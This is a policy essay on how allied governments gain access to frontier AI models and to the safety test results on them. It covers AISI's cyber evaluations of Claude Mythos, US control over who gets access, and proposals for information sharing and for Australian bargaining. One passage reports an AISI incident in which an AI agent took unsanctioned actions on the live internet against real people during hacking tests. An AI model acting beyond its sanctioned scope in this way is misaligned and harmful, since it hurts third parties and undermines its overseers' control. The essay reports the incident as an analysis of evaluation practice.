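# How states without frontier AI can check and contribute to safety assessments controlled by their allies

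## Who builds the models, who tests them and who depends on whom

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. A few companies build such models, and the leading ones (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) are American. Chinese companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek follow some months behind with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. Governments want to know what all these models can do, because a model that helps a programmer find faults in software can also help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Most governments cannot find out for themselves, so they rely on what the companies publish, what the US government chooses to share and, to a surprising degree, one British institute.

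The host state is the state whose law governs the company that built a model, usually the United States. A recipient state depends on the host state or its companies for access to models or for findings about their safety. Nearly every country is a recipient state, including rich ones with good scientists. Governments and analysts disagree about whether a recipient state should let the host decide what it sees, earn access through useful work, require it by law, or put the effort into preparing for AI's effects at home.

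### What testers do, and why they want to do it early

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. One such safeguard is a trained refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes how the UK's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), does this work. The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI's cheapest method is a set of questions that the model answers and a second model grades, using a marking scheme that experts wrote. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model software tools and a multi-step task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find something hidden in a target computer system. Red-teamers, specialists who play the attacker, probe the model by hand.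 Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

These methods take different amounts of time. AISI estimated that an automated round, including checks and reporting, would take one to two weeks, tests with manual effort another one to two weeks, and full red-teaming and uplift studies several weeks. The time a company allows before launch therefore determines which tests anyone can run.

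A score also depends on how much elicitation the tester does, meaning the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, added tools, further training or more computing power. A tester who does little of it will see a weaker model than a determined attacker would, and AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit a model's full ability. Finding a dangerous ability is good evidence that it exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is absent. AISI thought the science too young for any outside test to certify a model as safe. A recipient state that hears only "no serious concerns" therefore learns little unless it also knows how hard the testers tried.

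Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside tester to examine a model before its release. The company can then still repair a safeguard, restrict the first customers or delay the release, and a government can warn banks and hospitals. After release, a tester can often measure the same model through the ordinary paid service, but people who intend to misuse the model also have access to it. If the company has released the weights openly, nobody can recall the copies. AI Security Institute staff called the move to testing before release "a step change in prospective risk exposure".

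Models change after launch, when companies add tools or outsiders find new ways to draw out abilities, so early tests need repeating. Early findings are also most useful to a government that can act on the release itself. A recipient state with no legal hold on the company gets some chance to persuade it and some weeks of warning. How much the warning helps depends largely on whether the state's own agencies can use it.

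### Two layers of dependence

Recipient states depend on the companies, which mostly grant access voluntarily. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that focus on safety evaluations and have no regulatory powers. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the laboratories still set the terms of access case by case and differently for different parties. Even the US government relies on the companies' goodwill. An executive order of June 2026 provides for government review of up to 30 days, but the review is voluntary and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to *License to model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer.

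They also depend on the host state, which can forbid what a company would allow. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

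An allied government's access to a model depends separately on the laboratory and on Washington. It may spend years building trust with a laboratory and then lose access because of a letter from Washington, or it may have excellent relations with Washington and find the laboratory too busy to work with it. Washington has shown that it can stop a company from sharing a model abroad, but its published arrangements for examining models itself depend on the companies' consent.

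### How one finding reached a minister

In one well-documented case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, warned that the model was unusually good at hacking, and withheld it from the public. It instead offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. At that point, everything outsiders knew about the model came from Anthropic's own tests.

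The AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Claude Mythos Preview and ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Performance was still rising at the largest computing budget the testers allowed. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

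On 15 April two British ministers acted on this in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before, and its estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight. They asked company boards to put cyber risk on their next agenda. They left out the caution about undefended networks, which is understandable in a letter meant to prompt action, but it is a small example of how caveats can be lost when ministers report test results.

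Other governments had much less information during the same weeks. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic executives on 14 April and told The Logic (2026) that he was confident in his government's safety measures both before and after the meeting. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, learned how the model worked from conversations with the company but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission's AI Office had also held talks without gaining access, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Canada did join Project Glasswing in June, which, according to Global News (2026), lets participants scan their systems with the model. Such scans are valuable for finding a participant's own weaknesses, but they don't measure what an attacker could do with the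 model.

Someone could have broken this chain at each link. Anthropic could have withheld the model from AISI, as the Financial Times reported it did in September with the later Mythos 5.1. Comparable American organisations did get that model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The US government could have forbidden the test. AISI could have kept its results within the British government, or shared them with only some partners. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* mentions that findings feed into dealings with national security partners and "international counterparts", so some foreign officials, chosen by the British government, may well hear more than the public does.

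### Where the states stand

The United States hosts the leading AI companies and has its own testing centre, CAISI, within the standards agency NIST. The Commerce Secretary created CAISI in June 2025 out of the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and CAISI's full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST shortens this to CAISSI but still uses CAISI in news items. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies had only partly replaced the old term.

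NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* charges CAISI with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. CAISI must also represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It therefore has conflicting duties when an ally asks it for candid findings about an American model, perhaps with a view to regulating that model.

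The United Kingdom comes next on the scale. It initially put about £100 million into its institute, AISI, when the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff, according to Araujo and colleagues. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by TNW, still rates AISI's overall capacity above CAISI's. But AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Britain also has many of the people who do frontier work and a frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, which expanded its research agreement with AISI in December 2025. However, DeepMind's parent company is American, so that company, or the US government if it insists, has the final say over who sees DeepMind's models.

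Unlike Britain, the European Union has a regulator with legal powers over the companies that sell there, but until now it has done less testing. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, and Techzine reports that the agency did not receive version 5.1. A document from the Council of the EU says that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether such capabilities are available.

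Then comes a group of states with testing bodies of their own and no company level with the American leaders:

- Japan set up its institute in February 2024, soon after the British and American ones.
- South Korea hosted the 2024 summit at which governments first agreed to link these bodies, and the linked bodies' meeting in July 2026.
- Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre.
- Canada budgeted C$50 million. Its institute funds outside research and takes part in joint testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.
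- Australia came later, with an institute due in the first half of 2026. It has an agreement with Canada to exchange information on risks, methods and evaluations, which the Australian government's *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety* sets out, and another with AISI.
- France has a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA.
- Kenya is the only African state in the group, and the only one in it that was not among the original signatories in Seoul.

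All of these belong to the international network of testing bodies. Germany and Italy belong only through the EU, although Germany signed a joint statement on AI safety with the UK in June 2026. New Zealand shares secret intelligence with the United States but is not a member. China is not a member either, though it attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted at the time. Most other countries rely on published reports, open-weight models they can download, and whatever a friendly government tells them.

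### The Network

The network's founding text is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024 on behalf of ten states and the EU. The statement creates no legal obligations. The signatories referred to "openness, transparency, and reciprocity" and listed steps that their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate".

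The ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members, and by September 2024 the US government had named Kenya as the last of the initial group, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet for the meeting lists a mission statement, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, the results of a first joint testing exercise and a joint statement on risk assessment.

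The emphasis had shifted by December 2025, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Diego, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known in the field as the Network. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name omits "Safety", which the American member had dropped from its own name six months earlier.

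The members agree mostly on how to conduct evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) records agreement that testers should state what an evaluation is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report what elicitation they did, and give estimates of uncertainty. It lists "What information should be shared, and what should not?" among the open questions.

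The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is a careful manual for new testers who use existing question sets, with a section on elicitation. It leaves out agent evaluations, red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. The Mythos finding that alarmed British ministers came from agent evaluations, so the guidance does not cover the tests that governments currently care about most. However, the document says that many of its practices also apply to agents and that later documents may cover the rest.

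The Canadian institute published a case for the greatest possible transparency alongside the Seoul meeting. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that case as still allowing for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would be open about purpose and method but withhold dangerous chemical, biological or cyber test data and ways of defeating safeguards.

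Neither the Seoul statement nor these 2026 publications require members to give each other access to models, share unpublished results, or warn each other of bad findings before they become public. Such commitments appear in bilateral agreements. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Network membership gives states access to methods and contacts, but any sharing of more sensitive material has been between Britain and the United States.

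### The intelligence comparison

Governments have long dealt with a similar problem in intelligence sharing. In March 1946 British and American signals intelligence authorities signed a secret agreement, later called UKUSA, to continue their wartime cooperation in intercepting and decoding foreign communications. They would share by default, with exceptions by agreement, and neither side would deal with outsiders on these matters without the other's knowledge. Canada had joined by 1949 and Australia and New Zealand by 1956, forming the group now called the Five Eyes. The British and American governments did not publish the text until 2010.

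Intelligence sharing between allies is the best-documented case of unequal partners sharing secrets over a long period. One partner has always collected far more than the others, and the smaller ones have had to work out what to offer in return, how to keep the larger one's trust, and how far to rely on reports whose sources they could not see. Over decades, the partners developed rules to deal with these problems. Under originator control, whoever supplied a piece of information decides who else may see it and how they may use it. Partners can also attach caveats, which are written conditions that limit how the information is used or passed on. A state that wants early findings about frontier models will face the same problems and can learn from how these allies handled them.

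The comparison with the 1946 intelligence-sharing agreement between Britain and the United States has limits, most plainly over ownership. The agencies that signed it controlled the intercepts they promised to exchange, but the US government does not own Mythos or GPT-6, so a company would still have to carry out any promise from Washington to share access. The ally's interests also make sharing more awkward. British and American codebreakers mostly studied other countries, above all the Soviet Union, whereas a state that asks about a frontier model is asking an ally for unflattering facts about the ally's own industry.

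The other difference favours the recipient, because anyone with access to a model can retest it, whereas an intelligence analyst in Canberra often cannot go back to the human source behind an American report. Anyone with enough computing power and skill can test an open-weight model. AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. In the same month, AISI found that two others, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A state with no access agreements can therefore measure for itself roughly what frontier models could do half a year ago.

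Because a model can be retested, testers need to protect their questions more than their results. An intelligence agency that reveals what it learned from an agent in a foreign ministry may lose the agent, but a tester who reveals a model's score can still test the model again. If the test questions circulate, however, developers may train on them, knowingly or not, and later models will then score higher than their abilities justify.

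## The case for letting the host state decide what allies see

A recipient state could accept the host's judgement. The host government would examine a new model first, decide which allies to tell and in how much detail, and share more as the danger passes. The US government took roughly this approach in 2026. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) had already set out a more careful version, which sorts information item by item and leaves much of it open to allies.

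### Why the host would go first

Suppose that American testers find, three weeks before a launch, that a new model can break into software that thousands of hospitals use. Washington can press the company to delay the launch, get the software's maker to write a patch and, as it showed in June, use export controls to keep the model from foreigners. An ally that hears the same news can protect its own hospitals, but it has no legal power over the company. Every extra government that knows about the flaw also adds officials, contractors and computer systems through which the news could leak before the patch is released. So there is a decent case for first telling the people who can fix the flaw, and telling everyone else soon afterwards.

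American policy roughly follows this sequence. The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A voluntary review of up to 30 days comes before "other trusted partners" get such a model, and the government helps choose those partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms protect the company. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, the sort of duty a government owes first to its own public. It does not mention allied governments.

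In September 2026, a senior US official explained why the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and added, "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also describes the request as American review before any international partner. Washington withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

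The official's two reasons support quite different policies. Securing American systems first would delay an ally's access by some weeks, whereas the companies' nationality would justify withholding a model indefinitely. The first reason is better but incomplete, because the effect of going second depends on when the model launches. An ally loses little if it gets access before the public launch, but it loses nearly all its warning time if the company launches as soon as the American review ends. The executive order does not specify which should happen.

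Testing can also do harm, which gives the host another reason to limit who does it. AISI runs cyber tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, to see what a model can really do. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how this went wrong in July 2026. Staff ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. AISI is one of the most experienced government testers, so a host may reasonably worry about how a newer institute would cope. But an open internet connection would be just as risky in an American laboratory, so this worry is not a reason to favour the host. There is also no evidence that AISI lost access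 to Mythos 5.1 in September because of the incident. Anthropic did not explain its decision or link it to the July findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

The host state carries most of the risk from theft. If someone steals a model's weights, an American company loses its most valuable property and the United States loses part of its lead. The risk from misuse is shared more widely, because a criminal with a good hacking model can attack a hospital in any country. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argued that access to AI products and the effects of misuse both cross borders, so a state cannot fully protect even its own territory by regulating at home. The host has the best means of acting on a finding, but many other states need to know about it too.

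### What the companies gain from one gatekeeper

Britain found out early how limited a government is when its access is voluntary. In 2023 it asked the leading laboratories for their model weights. They refused, partly because giving the weights to one government would invite requests from many others, democratic or not. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the government dropped the request and that officials privately conceded they should never have made it.

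The two sides then compromised. AISI would test models on the companies' servers, and the companies would keep no logs of the tests. In return, AISI's testers would not type classified information into the models. They asked about a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, on the theory that a model that can give expert help with one can do so with the other. AISI also often kept its results from the public, citing security and intellectual property. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME.

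The American centre, CAISI, has since gained extensive access, also on a voluntary basis. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Its agreements also support testing in classified environments, where testers can presumably ask the questions that AISI had to disguise. Because a model without safeguards will answer requests that the public version refuses, a company that lends one out will want very few people to have access to it.

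CAISI is also meant to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). A company benefits because it negotiates one set of confidentiality terms and its engineers support one team of outside testers during the busy weeks before a launch. It can also refer foreign requests to CAISI. A company may face consequences later if it refuses a European regulator directly, but it has a good excuse if it can refer the regulator to Washington.

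But a host state that controls access can also stop a company from sharing with allies when it wants to, as Anthropic found in June. Stan reports that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, it said it was working with the US government to bring in domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible", which suggests it would have liked to share more widely. The companies' need for secrecy is a good argument for strict confidentiality terms, but it supports letting Washington choose the partners only if the companies and Washington want the same ones.

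### How Thurnherr's framework sorts information

In a paper for the British and American institutes, Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, asked what they should share with the international network of testing bodies. Thurnherr starts with the reasons to share. Common standards spare companies conflicting demands and make it harder for developers to shop around for the laxest country. Openness earns trust, and well-informed partners can take on some of the work. Thurnherr also warns that companies may stop cooperating with an institute that spreads their secrets, and that a leak could help a rival state or a criminal.

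The sorting itself goes as follows:

1. Check that sharing the item would do some good.
2. Ask whether the item includes proprietary or potentially sensitive information. The answer can be no, unclear or yes.
3. Ask whether a leak could advance research into stronger AI capabilities or increase national security risks. The possible answers are the same.
4. Share the item with the whole network by default if both answers are no. If either is unclear and neither is yes, decide case by case according to domestic priorities. If either is yes, keep the item from the network for now, and perhaps share it bilaterally with trusted allies.

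Thurnherr calls the resulting tiers "No Brainers", the "Gray Area" and "High Trust" information. The rule is lopsided because a single yes decides the outcome, however useful the item might be. A result that would save a partner's hospitals from an attack is treated the same as one that would merely interest its researchers. Benefits can affect the decision only in the middle tier, where the sharing institute weighs them by its own country's priorities.

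### Four items worked through

Evaluation software is the easy case. Inspect, AISI's platform for running tests, is open source. It contains no company secrets and cannot leak, so the institutes should share it by default. A new institute that adopts it saves months of programming but still needs a model to test.

It is harder to decide whether to share detailed elicitation methods, which can come with the test tasks themselves. They would let more institutes run serious tests, but people who want a dangerous ability for its own sake could use them too. Thurnherr puts these methods in the middle tier, though one could argue for the top tier, since the paper says a leak could help malicious actors. The category is too broad, and Thurnherr recommends splitting such categories in future work. An ally needs to know how many hours the testers spent, how much computing power they used and whether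 they had a version without safeguards in order to judge how much weight to give a finding of "no serious concerns". Those facts are fairly harmless. The exact prompts that got past a refusal are dangerous, but a host doesn't need to withhold the other facts just because they are in the same file.

Pre-release test results that are shared after the release also fall in the middle tier. A company may resent having its model's weaknesses shared, but by then its rivals can test the model themselves, so it has less to protect. The risk of sharing also depends heavily on how much detail the results include. According to TIME, British and American testers who jointly examined a version of Claude in 2024 reported that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". Readers of that finding learn that the safeguards were weak, but not how to defeat them.

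The same results move to the most restricted tier if they are shared before the release, although only the date has changed. An unreleased model's scores are a commercial secret. Competitors could learn from them what is coming, and Thurnherr notes that leaked results can lead others to pursue research they had not thought promising. A rival state could use them to close the gap with the United States or Britain. The company gave access voluntarily, so it may also refuse next time. The answer to the first question is therefore yes, which is enough by itself to put the results in this tier, and the answer to the second is probably yes too. The model's weights and pre-release access to the model also belong in this tier.

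This is awkward for a recipient state, because only results shared before release give it time to prepare. Under the framework, it can get them only as a trusted ally with a bilateral agreement. Thurnherr does not say what makes an ally trusted.

### How the argument holds up in 2026

Thurnherr counts Britain among the states that hold information, because frontier companies operate there and AISI has unusual capacity. AISI still holds the methods and software it created, but its knowledge of unreleased models turned out to depend on Washington, and in September 2026 it was waiting for American review like everyone else. A state can therefore hold one kind of information while relying on an ally for another. Britain's dependence also deprives smaller allies of a second source, since a government that got nothing from Washington might otherwise have heard something from London. Nobody outside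 the United States can now correct an American decision to withhold too much.

The paper acknowledges that its categories depend on conditions that may not last. The two institutes might lose their advantage in information, the network might change, and keeping companies friendly might matter less if governments gained the power to compel them. That last condition has not changed much in the United States, where testing is still voluntary. Secrecy also loses value with time. Open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by only about half a year, and once anyone can download a comparable model, withholding an old capability score from an ally protects very little. Thurnherr's tiers change only once, at release, and a host that used them would do well to add a later date when results become shareable unless someone gives a reason to withhold them.

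The harder problem is who answers the two questions. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. Under the department's 2025 statement, its job is to "enhance U.S. innovation", assess the state of international AI competition and ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards", in addition to resisting foreign regulation. The White House order also lists "global AI dominance" among its aims. Suppose CAISI finds that the safeguards on a leading American model fail easily. Publishing the details would help attackers, but it would also hurt sales and encourage foreign regulators. CAISI would therefore have reason to withhold them whether it was protecting security or the company, and an ally that heard nothing couldn't tell which. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained in the 2025 statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security",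 and an ally could fairly raise the same worry about withheld test results.

This means allies have to take CAISI's good faith on trust, though none of it is evidence that CAISI has suppressed a finding for commercial reasons. Ho and colleagues, writing about a possible international commission of AI experts, wanted a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers who act on their states' political and economic interests. CAISI has no obvious buffer of that kind. But an ally with AI companies of its own, or with a law to enforce against American ones, is not neutral either, and a host has some reason to be wary of giving that ally a rival's unreleased test scores.

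The case for letting the host state decide is therefore strongest for dangerous details and for a short period before release. It is much weaker for the main result, which an ally can use to warn its hospitals without learning how the attack works.

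## The case for earning access by being a useful ally

An ally that doesn't want to depend on Washington's discretion can try to give Washington a reason to share. Merchant (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes this case for Australia in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*. Merchant proposes "managed dependence", in which Australia would accept that it relies on the United States for frontier AI and bargain over the terms before anything goes wrong. The resulting ties would also give Washington more to lose by cutting Australia off.

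The argument starts from the cost of developing AI at home. The most detailed Australian plan for doing so would cost A$4.5–5 billion over five years, whereas Merchant cites an estimate of around US$500 billion for frontier development. France and Canada have invested heavily in their national companies, Mistral and Cohere, but Merchant judges that both are falling further behind. Australian-owned data centres would still depend on American-designed chips. Even a copy of a closed model's weights in a secure Australian facility would become outdated unless the company kept supplying new versions.

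Merchant sets two conditions for good access. Australia should get the most capable models on the same terms as American users, and American companies should reliably supply computing capacity inside Australia for sensitive work. Both conditions concern the use of models, and a government can use a model without learning what its developer's tests found. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, is in roughly this position. Its director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that the agency had the most advanced models available, but it was learning about AI agents' misbehaviour "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Managed dependence helps with safety assessment only if the state also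 bargains for test access and findings.

### Three sets of negotiations

Merchant would have Australia negotiate with the US government, with the laboratories and with the companies that run data centres.

Australia can negotiate access with Washington through a Technology Prosperity Deal, a framework for technology cooperation that the United States has already signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea. The two countries agreed to develop one in October 2025, at a meeting that also produced a critical minerals framework. Merchant infers that minerals and defence got Australia into the negotiations. Australia should insist that the deal be kept separate from other negotiations, since Washington suspended the British one over unrelated trade issues, and that it list access to frontier AI as a priority. The British deal promises little on testing. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding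 between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government has a clause on CAISI and AISI that covers best practice in measurement, a better understanding of advanced models and exchanges of staff, but doesn't mention access to models.

Merchant also wants the deal to exempt Australia from US export controls on frontier models. The precedent is AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Washington certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which made Australia eligible for defence trade without licences. Under the proposed exemption, Washington would similarly trust Australia to keep frontier capabilities from reaching an adversary. An order like the June 2026 ban on foreign nationals would then not apply to Australians.

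The exemption would give Australia only limited protection. Anthropic responded to the June order by suspending access for everyone, Americans included, so an exempt Australia would have lost the models too. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, and an exemption from export controls would not cover such a request. Merchant recognises that the US government can pressure companies informally. Protection against that would have to come from the political consequences of offending a close partner.

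The talks over data centres are the most straightforward. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon want land, electricity and planning approval, all of which Australia controls. Merchant proposes making approval conditional on commitments about capacity, continuity and price for sensitive work. Testers would need that capacity to run classified evaluations of closed models in Australia. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI and information officer, told the September inquiry that the military could not rely on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Moving the servers to Australia reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the US government can still give orders to an American operator. Amazon's cloud company will run Australia's Top Secret cloud from 2027, and the government has no other platform at that classification.

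### What the laboratories have signed

Merchant wants the laboratories to promise governments timely access to new releases, at full capability and on classified systems, but the laboratories promise much less in the published memoranda.

Google DeepMind has made the firmest commitment. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months. The memorandum does not define that phrase or specify whether access comes before release or includes versions without safeguards.

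OpenAI's commitment is vaguer. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to work together to understand capabilities and security risks. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for continued research with AISI on the same subjects. Neither mentions access to unreleased models, and all three British memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding.

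Australia signed its first memorandum with a laboratory, Anthropic, on 1 April 2026. The published text (Australian Government, 2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's AI Safety Institute, but it has no legal effect and does not commit either side to future arrangements. In its announcement, Anthropic went further and said it would share findings on emerging capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations. Tim Ayres, the minister who signed, more cautiously described the company's "intent" and "options for future collaboration". An Australian official who wanted to hold Anthropic to its word would do better to quote its announcement than the memorandum.

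Merchant rates the British memoranda above the Australian one because each commits a laboratory to deploying AI in government. This reading is generous because the companies mostly agreed to explore or identify ways of doing so. On safety testing, only DeepMind's promise clearly goes beyond what Australia got. The memoranda do establish contacts and expectations, which help when a minister needs to call someone. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, Britain had no contractual claim to it. According to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), Washington relented after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

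### What makes an asset worth bargaining with

To get better terms, Australia needs something the United States wants. Merchant sets three tests for such an asset:

- It must be critical, so that other parts of the AI supply chain cannot work without it.
- It must be hard to substitute, so that the United States cannot redesign the chain to avoid needing it.
- It must be scarce, so that the United States has few other places to get it, now or later.

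Gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, shows how the tests work. Merchant sees no near-term way to do without it at scale, and China produces about 98% of it. A planned Australian refinery would supply about 32% of the gallium produced outside China. Merchant considers that too little for real leverage, but a second refinery would raise the share to 55%. Ordinary data centres fail the scarcity test, since American cloud companies have announced about US$16.5 billion of investment in Australia but also US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$36.2 billion in India.

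Merchant applies the same criteria to safety testing. The US government needs to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and it has no acceptable substitute for testing. But general testing capacity is no longer scarce. Several governments now have it, and private British firms that check AI systems earned about £1 billion in 2024. Another small institute running the usual tests would give Washington little it cannot get elsewhere.

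Classified national-security testing looks more promising. It requires security clearances, compatible computer systems and a long habit of sharing secrets, which the Five Eyes already have and a new institute cannot buy. Australia also has relevant skills through ASD's REDSPICE programme, worth A$9.9 billion over ten years, which trains people to attack and defend computer networks. Cyber evaluations of models require similar skills. Some REDSPICE staff work below top-secret level, so they could more easily collaborate with the civilian institute.

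Even so, classified testing passes Merchant's first test only if that test is read loosely. Testing as a whole may be critical to the United States, but Australia would supply only a small part of it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations without British testing, so American developers seem unlikely to delay a launch for Australian testing. Merchant concedes that the United States could do the work itself, or that another Five Eyes member could do it first. Australia would be harder to replace if it contributed knowledge that American testers lack, and Merchant points to its expertise on China and its ties to Southeast Asia.

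### Why Merchant rejects threats

A state that keeps its options open between Washington and Beijing would have to meet a fourth condition, which is being able to threaten credibly to withhold its asset. Merchant considers such threats "incoherent" for a close ally. Australian minerals and data centres are valuable to the United States partly because they come from a country it trusts, and a threat would damage that trust. Merchant therefore recommends cooperative leverage, meaning bargaining power that comes from being hard to do without. Washington need not guard against betrayal by such a partner, so it can offer more. The model is defence, where Australia gained access to advanced American technology by hosting US forces and sharing intelligence, without ever threatening to stop.

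However, a host can take such an ally's help for granted. If Washington knows that Australia will never hold anything back, it has less reason to offer anything in return. *Australia's Albanese says AUKUS remains 'full steam ahead' after Trump call* (Jose, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a call between Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and President Trump. Albanese said in August that the defence pact was going well, and that he had used the call to urge Trump to exempt Australia fully from tariffs. Years of close defence ties had not settled the trade question, and they may not settle access to AI.

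Merchant's plan also includes some hard bargaining. Australia would make planning approval conditional on service terms, which means refusing companies that won't accept them. In practice, Australia would press American companies but avoid threatening the US government.

### The proposed Five Eyes workstream

Merchant's most concrete proposal for safety testing is a Five Eyes workstream on AI security, convened by Australia. Members' testing bodies would jointly evaluate the cyber risks of major open-weight models, members' security agencies would develop a shared view of the threat, and analysts would combine the test results with intelligence. For example, if testers found that a Chinese model was good at breaking into the systems that control power stations, intelligence analysts might know whether a hostile group was already using it, which no laboratory test can reveal.

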